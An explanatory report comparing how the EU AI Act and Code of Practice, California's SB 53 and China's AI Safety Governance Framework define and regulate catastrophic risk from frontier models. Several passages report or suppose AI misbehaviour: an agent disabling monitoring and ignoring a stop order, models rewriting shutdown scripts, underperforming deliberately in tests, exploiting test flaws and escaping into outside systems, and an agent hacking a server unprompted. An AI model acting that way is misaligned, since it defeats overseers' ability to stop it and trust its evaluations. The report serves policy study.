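# How Chinese, EU and US Rules Address Frontier AI Models and Catastrophic Risk

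## The three sets of rules and where they came from

AI companies now build models that can write software, plan research and operate computers with little supervision. The European Union, the US state of California and China each have rules for the most capable models, and nearly all of these rules are newer than 2023. The EU has a binding regulation and a voluntary code, California has a statute that relies mostly on disclosure, and China has an advisory framework and binding rules on public AI services. All three sets of rules respond to the possibility that a model could escape human control, carry out a large cyberattack or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

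### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a chemistry paper, and that other companies can build it into their own products. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary two years later.

Technically, a model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers start with arbitrary values, then use computers to adjust them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a huge body of text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, while EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 belongs in its top category. A single chip sustaining 10^15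 operations a second would need nearly 3,200 years to perform 10^26, and 10,000 such chips would need a little under four months.

Lawmakers use compute because capability, which is what they care about, is hard to define in a statute and hard to measure before the model exists. The EU reasons in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and it uses compute as a proxy because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Developers can also estimate compute in advance. California's frontier AI law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) tells the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute count does well on the first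 two criteria and less well on the third, since the developer holds the records. It is also only a rough indicator of capability, because a smaller model with better data or training methods can match a larger, older one.

### The dangers that the rules address

Weapons are the most familiar worry. The European Commission's questions and answers on the EU law give the example of models lowering the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons as a systemic risk. For instance, a person with little laboratory training might ask a model why a culture of a dangerous pathogen keeps dying, and get troubleshooting advice that used to require an experienced colleague.

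A cyberattack in this context is one that a model carries out or makes far easier. For example, a model might find a flaw in an electricity grid's software, write the code to exploit it and cut the power to a region. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* includes attacks on grids and financial systems among its examples. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has already sharply raised the automation, scale and sophistication of network attacks, and that this is shifting the balance between attack and defence.

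Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a company might give a long programming job to an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. The agent might switch off the monitoring that slows it down, hide this from the engineers and keep working after they tell it to stop. The same Chinese preface also discusses the later prospect of models that improve themselves, and whether the speed and direction of the technology could go beyond what people can foresee and control.

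In SB 53, the California legislature gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its reasons for acting. The EU and China address a wider range of risks. When the EU's enforcement powers began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing Chinese concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's constant attention to information content. The legal definitions of harm also differ enough to change the outcome in some cases.

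### The European Union

The EU's main instrument is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The rules for frontier models are in Chapter V, which places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. It adds further duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable ones.

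The Act applies in stages. Under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the article that lets the Commission fine model providers did not start on that date. For a year, providers had legal duties that nobody could enforce. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The Commission had announced that enforcement would begin one year after the duties for new models and two years after for existing ones, so it cannot enforce the duties against models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027.

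That timetable comes from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), which announced the Act's companion document. Chapter V states its duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice sets out what a company can do to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. The Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is for the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, which the Commission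 says means more paperwork and less legal certainty.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, after standards for high-risk systems had fallen behind schedule. The amendment delayed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the postponement did not directly affect the powers over model providers.

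Those powers belong to the AI Office, a body within the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models throughout the EU. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office.

### California

California's law began with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to file safety plans with California's attorney general and to be able to turn the models off. The attorney general could have held a developer liable when a model under its direct control caused harm or put the public in imminent danger. The bill also covered companies that supply computing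 power for training, and it would have created a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. Newsom nevertheless agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that California had no role in national security questions, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He insisted, however, that any such law be based on an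 empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

To get that analysis, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models the same month, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they handle severe risks and others have some way to check. In a passage quoted in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the group wrote that the evidence for weapons risks from novices using AI, and for loss-of-control concerns, had grown even since its March 2025 draft, and it pointed to the companies' own reporting of capability jumps.

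Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53, which at that point covered protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. On 9 July 2025 he announced amendments that added transparency duties drawn from the working group's report. The July version required incident reports to go to the attorney general, while the final one requires them to go to the state's emergency services office. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

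The signed law still selects models by training compute, with a revenue test added for the heaviest duties, so the complaint about size in Newsom's veto message applies to it almost as well. The legislature partly conceded this, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. The law differs from the vetoed bill mainly in requiring less. It drops the shutdown requirement, the liability for harm and the new board. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the bill passed, called it narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch", and noted that it prescribed no particular standards for companies' safety plans.

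Two state offices do most of the supervising. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a reporting portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents confidentially, and developers can use it to file summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use. Only the California Attorney General can sue a company for civil penalties.

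This comparison uses a California law, SB 53, to represent the United States because, as of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general statute on frontier AI. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as filling that gap and as a model for the country, and reported that 32 of the top 50 AI companies were in the state. Brookings argues that the law works as a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. That is plausible for documents a company writes once and publishes to everyone. But SB 53 is still a state law, which excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it.

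### China

China has had binding rules on generative AI for longer than the EU or the US. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services open to the public. Brookings summarises the Chinese requirements as algorithm registration, content moderation and security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion. Certain public services must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator for AI services, before launch. This procedure is known as filing. The rules mostly guard against harmful or politically unwelcome content reaching the public.

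China addresses weapons, cyberattack and loss of control in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it, and Sheehan and Singer call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was released on 9 September 2024 to put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China had announced the year before. A new version has followed every September, timed to the country's annual cybersecurity week. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the week's opening ceremony in Jinan.

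The yearly revisions track what AI systems could do at the time. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, described the sequence in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a broadcast interview. Version 1.0 concentrated on risks inherent in the technology and in its application. Version 2.0 paid more attention to indirect effects on employment and ethics. It also introduced principles for grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 turns to agents, because models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and their actions in software can now affect the physical world. A separate appendix covers how to manage the risks of agents.

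The Framework is guidance, and companies don't break the law merely by ignoring it. Wen added that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, which seems plausible given its origins. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the guidance of the CAC, the regulator that decides which public AI services may launch, and that the CAC's own data and technology support centre took part in the drafting. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

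The table lists the instruments in force in December 2026, with the body that supervises or maintains each one.

| Regime | Instrument | Date | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, Chapter V (binding regulation) | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began | AI Office |
| EU | Code of Practice (voluntary) | Final version 10 July 2025 | AI Office |
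| California | SB 53 (state statute) | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES for reports; Attorney General for penalties |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services (binding) | 15 August 2023 | CAC |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (guidance) | Released 14 September 2026 | TC260, under CAC guidance |

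## What counts as a catastrophic or systemic risk

California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and China's Framework cover overlapping dangers but define them differently. The definitions matter because developers only have to look for risks that fall within them. SB 53 sets a numerical threshold and lists the only causes that count. The AI Act defines systemic risk in general terms, and the Code of Practice names four specific risks and sets out a procedure for finding others. China's Framework catalogues a broad range of risks and uses the term "catastrophic risk" without a numerical threshold.

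### California's floor and its three routes

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in mass harm because of the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it. The statute sets the floor at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, had used 500 million dollars. All of the harm has to arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

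- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition concerns risk, so it can apply before anyone is harmed. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an attack that killed 30 people and badly injured 25 would meet the threshold. Property includes intangible property, so stolen funds and destroyed data count. Whether lost output counts is less certain. A cyberattack that closed a region's factories for a week without damaging anything in them could cost more than a billion dollars, but lawyers could still dispute whether anyone had lost property.

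The weapons route applies even if a human does nearly all the work, as long as the model's help is expert-level. The route for cyberattacks and crimes covers only what a model does without meaningful supervision. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital network, directing it at every step, and patients die because the wards lose their systems. Unless the model also evaded someone's control, the attack falls outside the definition, however many people die. The definition would cover the same attack if the gang handed the whole job to an agent and left it unsupervised. The legislature seems to have wanted to single out harm from the model's own conduct. But a gang directing a capable model is also dangerous, and both the Code of Practice and China's Framework cover that case.

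Loss of control can qualify without a weapon or a crime, but only if it causes mass harm or creates a foreseeable risk of it. For example, an incident would qualify if an agent running equipment at a chemical plant ignored an instruction to stop and caused a large enough explosion.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion for public information could matter a good deal in biology. A model that recites a published protocol adds little, so excluding that is reasonable, but the exclusion doesn't cover troubleshooting advice fitted to one person's failing culture,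 because no public source contains it in that form. Under the federal exclusion, a lawful military use of a model is not a catastrophic risk, even if it kills many people.

The list of routes is also hard to extend. California's Department of Technology annually reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Adding a fourth route would require the legislature to act.

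### The EU's formula and the Code's four risks

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build products on a model and the people who use those products.

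This definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial loss, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Its main limit is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A danger that an older, cheaper model poses just as well is therefore not, strictly, a systemic risk. The benchmark also changes as models improve. A skill that only the best models had in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027, and a provider could then argue that the risk is no longer specific to the frontier, even though the danger to the public has, if anything, grown.

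The Act's Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Recitals create no duties of their own, so these examples help a court or the AI Office interpret the definition but do not add to it.

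The Code of Practice turns the formula into something a company can work with. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to assess:

- **CBRN.** The model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person to design, acquire or release a weapon, or by making an attack much worse.
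- **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible origins in the Code include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model that creates or improves other AI systems by itself.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, whether by lowering the skill an attacker needs or by finding and exploiting flaws automatically.
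- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The same four risks appear in the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR based this sample company document on the Code's third draft, so the list was stable before the experts delivered the final text.

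Besides these four, a signatory has to list other risks that could stem from its model, working from the Act's headings of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It uses what it knows about the model and similar models, including past incidents, and anything the AI Office or the Scientific Panel has told it. It then analyses each listed risk using the Code's essential tests, which repeat Article 3(65). Other characteristics count towards a finding of systemic risk without deciding it, such as harm that spreads quickly, compounds or cascades, is hard to reverse, or can start with a very small number of people. The signatory also considers possible sources of the risk, such as the model's capabilities, a tendency to deceive its users, or the tools and access that people give it. For each risk it identifies as systemic, it writes scenarios describing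 how the harm could happen.

The weakness of this procedure is that the provider itself decides whether a new risk is systemic, and every risk it adds brings more testing and paperwork. A conscientious provider might use the procedure to catch an unlisted danger, but a less conscientious one could complete every step and conclude that the four listed risks were enough. The AI Office would need good information of its own to show otherwise.

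Companies also have to translate a risk into something they can test. The sample framework from METR (2025), which combines wording from SB 53 with the Code's measures, defines tiers for each systemic risk by what the model can do and estimates when the company may reach the higher ones. For example, a tier for cyber offence might begin when a model can break into a well-defended network without help, which is much easier to check than how many people would be hurt.

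### China's growing catalogue

China's Framework has covered loss of control and weapons since its first version, although neither was prominent. In the 2024 text, TC260 listed loss of control under ethical risks, at the end of the section on how people use AI, and treated it as a future concern. It described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) highlighted this passage, though most of the Framework dealt with nearer-term problems.

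TC260 listed weapons under the misuse of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covered automated cyberweapons. As DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) noted, Version 1.0 also raised the idea of special treatment for systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a certain level, though TC260 did not set that level.

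Version 2.0 went further on both weapons and loss of control. On weapons, it shifted the emphasis to knowledge. Training data contain basic theory from nuclear, biological, chemical and missile science, and without proper controls extremist groups could use a model to turn that theory into a weapons capability. Version 2.0 also raised loss of control from an entry in the list to one of its governing principles. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the new version discussed catastrophic risks in more depth, and that it paid much more attention to open-source models because Chinese developers were releasing so many of them.

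Official opinion in China was not fully settled. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. The newsletter also noted that China's white paper on arms control discussed combining AI with dual-use chemicals but not the other weapons risks or cyber misuse.

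By September 2026 the tone had changed. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published the day version 3.0 came out, reported that warnings from researchers at the US company Anthropic had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), which urges China and the United States to share safety information, quoted this warning as a sign of official concern. TC260 called for attention and vigilance but did not specify a degree of self-improvement at which anyone should act.

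The body of version 3.0 is more concrete. Under risks inherent in models, TC260 added an entry on behaviour that departs from what people expect. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the text gives three kinds of example from industry reports:

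- Some models, told to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems.

TC260 did not name the models or the reports, so readers cannot judge from the box how often these things happened or under what conditions. But its conclusion is sound. Such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and makes its safety tests harder to trust.

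The cybersecurity section of version 3.0 distinguishes between AI helping attackers and AI starting attacks by itself. Attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, or build weapons that attack autonomously and pass them on. Defenses that rely on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code may fail. The entry on autonomous attacks describes an agent that forms the intention to attack while carrying out a legitimate task, breaks through security boundaries and, in a serious case, causes a widespread incident without warning. A second box refers to studies and tests in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks, got past the limits of their test environments and connected to outside networks.

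The phrase "catastrophic risk" appears in the opening principles, where TC260 undertakes to study consensus norms for dealing with such risks. The principles also call for timely measures against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The reference to human survival and development comes closest to SB 53's minimum threshold, and it covers only the most extreme outcomes.

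Version 2.0 of the Framework grades risks on five levels, and version 3.0 devotes Appendix 1 to grading. Under the principles of version 3.0, the grade depends on the scenario in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of use. A customer-service chatbot in one shop would score low on all three. The same model would score higher on scenario if it helped to run a power grid, and higher on scale if a hundred million people used it. Regulators and companies are then supposed to match their measures to the grade. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who described the Framework's history, made a similar point in a China Central Television interview (excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). Wen argued that safety measures should follow the level of the specific risks that appear as the technology develops, and that the goal is not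 a fixed balance between safety and innovation.

Two of the three criteria concern how people use a system, so the grading suits products better than models in a laboratory. The catalogue is also very broad. Version 3.0 lists models that deceive their evaluators alongside invented facts in chatbot answers, badly labelled training data and foreign export controls on chips. A company looking for guidance on catastrophic risk has to work out largely for itself which entries are relevant.

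### Four hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly on borderline cases. The table gives the outcome under each regime for four hypothetical ones, and the reasons follow.

| Case | SB 53 | AI Act and Code | China's Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent hacks a company and does $10 million of damage | Listed conduct, but far below the floor | Not systemic alone, but evidence of two named risks | Yes, a named risk |
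| Harm builds up over many small events | Probably not | Yes, if it depends on frontier capabilities | Yes, as misuse or social harm |
| Mass political manipulation | No | Yes, a named risk | Yes |
| A lab's internal model speeds up its successors | Only if it could lead to mass harm by a listed route | Yes, as a possible origin of loss of control | Yes, as a warning without a threshold |

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to collect its competitors' prices. When a competitor's website blocks it, the agent finds a flaw in the server, breaks in and corrupts the order database, causing $10 million in damage. Nobody told it to do this or was supervising it. Under SB 53 this is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and arguably also a case of evading the user's control. The harm is not catastrophic, because the damage is one per cent of the $1 billion floor. But the definition covers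 foreseeable risks, so the developer still has to consider what the incident shows about the agent. If the agent could have done the same to a hospital network or a payment system, the incident is evidence that a much larger harm was foreseeable.

Under the EU definition one hack of this size would hardly have a significant impact on the Union market either. The Code's categories ask about the model, however, and a model that breaks into a live server on its own initiative bears directly on both cyber offence and loss of control. A signatory would have to take that into account when it assesses those risks. China's Framework fits the case best, since the entry on autonomous attacks describes almost exactly this sequence. Its grading would then probably put the incident fairly low, because the scenario is ordinary and the scale small. (Whether the developer has to report such a hack depends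 on separate rules.)

California's SB 53 may not cover harm that builds up slowly over many small events. If an agent ran a fraud operation unsupervised for two years and took $1,500 from each of a million people, the losses would total $1.5 billion, and the law lists theft by false pretences. Whether the law covered the fraud would then depend on the words "single incident", which it does not define. The attorney general could argue that one continuous scheme by one agent is one incident. If the same model instead helped thousands of unrelated fraudsters steal the same amount, that argument would fail, and the requirement that the model act unsupervised would not be met.

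The EU definition has no such obstacle. It refers to reach and to harm that can spread at scale, and the Code counts compounding effects towards a finding of systemic risk. The difficulty is its link to high-impact capabilities. If an older model could write the same fraudulent messages, a provider could attribute the harm to cheap AI in general rather than to frontier models. China's Framework sets neither condition. Under it, a greater scale of use raises the risk grade, and the risks covered include both criminal misuse and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. California's definition is clearly the weakest on this case, and the gap is significant because much of the plausible harm from AI would arrive in small amounts.

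**Mass political manipulation.** Before an election, a campaign group could use a model to hold millions of private conversations with voters who believe they are talking to a neighbour, fitting each conversation to what the model has learned about the voter. SB 53 does not count this as a catastrophic risk, because it causes no deaths or property loss and persuasion is not one of the three routes to harm that the statute lists. Counting it might also have invited a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech in the United States.

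Under the Code, it is a central example of harmful manipulation. The Code limits this category somewhat by referring to strategic distortion through means such as deception and personal targeting. A party that puts an openly labelled chatbot on its website would fall well outside the category. A cheap network of automated accounts might also fall outside it if the network did nothing that required a frontier model.

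China's Framework has covered this risk since version 1.0, which warned that AI could spread false information, shape public opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs. The EU text is about voters who do not know that someone is influencing them, while the Chinese rules are also about social order and content that the state considers unlawful. Under the binding rules on generative AI, a service may not produce material that incites people to overturn the socialist system. A model that helped a citizen organise a peaceful campaign against the government could break the Chinese rules but would not be a systemic risk under the Code.

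Suppose a laboratory trains a model, never releases it, and uses thousands of copies to design experiments and write code for the next generation, so that a year's progress now takes two months. No one has been harmed, and the model has done what its developer wanted. This is not yet a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the statute does not list faster research as a route to catastrophe. Internal deployment is not exempt, though, since the statute's definition includes a developer's own "use" of a model. The developer would have to ask whether this arrangement creates a foreseeable and material risk that a model evades control and causes mass harm. Reasonable people at the same company could disagree, and the statute sets no numerical threshold for how likely the harm has to be.

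The Code comes closer, because it lists autonomous creation or improvement of AI systems among the possible sources of loss of control, so signatories have to assess the acceleration itself. It is hard to say whether the EU's duties cover a model that never leaves the laboratory. TC260's preface addresses self-improvement more directly than either Western text, but TC260's grading criteria are poorly suited to such a model. It would score high on intelligence and very low on scale of use, although an internal model with few users may be the most consequential one in the country.

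### A numerical floor or open categories

The main argument for California's approach is that its definition is practical to apply. A company's lawyers can read it and tell engineers which scenarios to analyse. Because the duties are narrow, smaller companies do not have to assess every social effect AI might have. A numerical threshold also limits the regulator's discretion. An attorney general cannot respond to bad publicity by classifying a chatbot's insults as a catastrophe. Under a broad category, especially one as broad as China's, officials can choose what to emphasise, and political priorities can crowd out safety.

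A minimum harm threshold set in deaths and dollars also encourages companies to model risk quantitatively, which AIGI (2025), the AI governance initiative of Oxford's Martin School, describes as best practice in nuclear safety and aviation. Quantitative modelling shows what danger a system poses, whereas a capability test shows only that a harmful capability exists. It also shows whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe.

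SB 53's floor fixes the size of the harm but leaves its probability to the words "foreseeable and material". Suppose a company estimates that its model creates a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of an engineered outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, and the worst case is two thousand times the floor. One developer could call that risk material and another could disagree, and neither would clearly be wrong. AIGI also accepts that any estimate of some risks would be unacceptably uncertain. For those risks, it recommends working systematically through scenarios and sources of risk, which is close to what the Code already requires.

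Loss of control is the clearest example of a risk that is hard to estimate. The warning signs in TC260's box, such as a model that disables its shutdown script or underperforms on purpose, harm nobody when they occur. Under a definition based on mass harm, they matter only if someone can connect them to a large enough disaster, and that connection will always be speculative the first time. Deliberate underperformance also distorts the estimate, because a company judges whether its model could help to kill more than 50 people largely by testing what the model can do. A model that hides its abilities during tests will seem less dangerous than it is. An open category such as loss of control lets a regulator treat the behaviour as significant without waiting for a casualty estimate. The California legislature seems to have recognised some of this, because its separate rules on incidents include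 certain kinds of deception by models even when no one is hurt.

Open categories also leave room for harms that no one predicted. A statute written in 2015 would probably not have covered manipulation through millions of private conversations. The Code's procedure lets companies add such a risk to their assessments without a new law. TC260 can add one every September, as it did with agents, while California has to pass a bill. However, open categories create uncertainty for companies, and a company that applies the procedure to itself may identify very few risks.

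On balance, the Code is better designed for finding danger early. Its four named risks give companies most of the clarity that a numerical floor would, and its open part covers some of the risks the list misses. A floor is more useful when a finding carries a severe penalty, because companies should be able to know in advance where the line is. But SB 53 uses its floor mainly to decide what companies must consider and disclose, and for that purpose a billion dollars and 50 people are high thresholds.

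## Which models and developers are covered

The three regimes use different criteria to decide which companies they cover. The EU considers how much computing power was used to train a model and whether the model is available to people in Europe. California considers computing power and then the developer's revenue. China's safety duties apply to companies that offer a service to the public, whatever the size of the underlying model. In October 2026, China also drafted export restrictions with the same compute threshold as California's law, 10^26 operations.

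### The EU's presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. Testing for these directly would be slow and contested, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at about that level. These were leading models in 2023 and early 2024, when legislators were settling the text. The count is cumulative and, under Recital 111, includes pre-training (the long first run on general data), generating synthetic training data, and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material).

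A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so they may know early that they will cross the threshold and have to notify the Commission before training ends. The provider can then try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. A company might do this if it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turned out no better than much smaller ones. The Commission can reject the argument, and a provider whose model it has designated as posing systemic risk must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

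The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It weighs criteria in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. Another criterion is market impact, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

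The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market includes offering it for download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative in the EU first. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer can stay outside the Act's scope by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

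Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

### California's two thresholds

SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The law counts the operations a developer intends to use, so it can apply on the first day of a large enough run. The total also includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material changes. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then improves it in rounds of 10^25 each, the model passes the threshold in the fourth round, although no single run exceeds it.

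The statute's drafting leaves a gap when two companies share the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another adds 10^25 operations of its own. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, enough to pass the threshold. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing, and neither company has. On that reading the model is a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody owes any duties for it. The EU rules would still cover it, because the original model had already passed 10^25 and the second company added far less than a third of the original's computing.

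The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward this threshold, so a company cannot avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Frontier developers below the threshold still have to report incidents and publish some information when they release a model.

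Revenue is a reasonable measure of which developers can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. A laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors and sells nothing stays in the lighter tier, even if its model is the most capable in the world. A company whose sales grow from $200 million one year to $3 billion the next also stays there until the end of the second year.

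California's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company is based, although a California court would still need some connection between a foreign company and the state. Changing either threshold takes a new law, and the Department of Technology's annual review, first due by 1 January 2027, can only recommend changes. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust its own threshold.

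### Working out the compute

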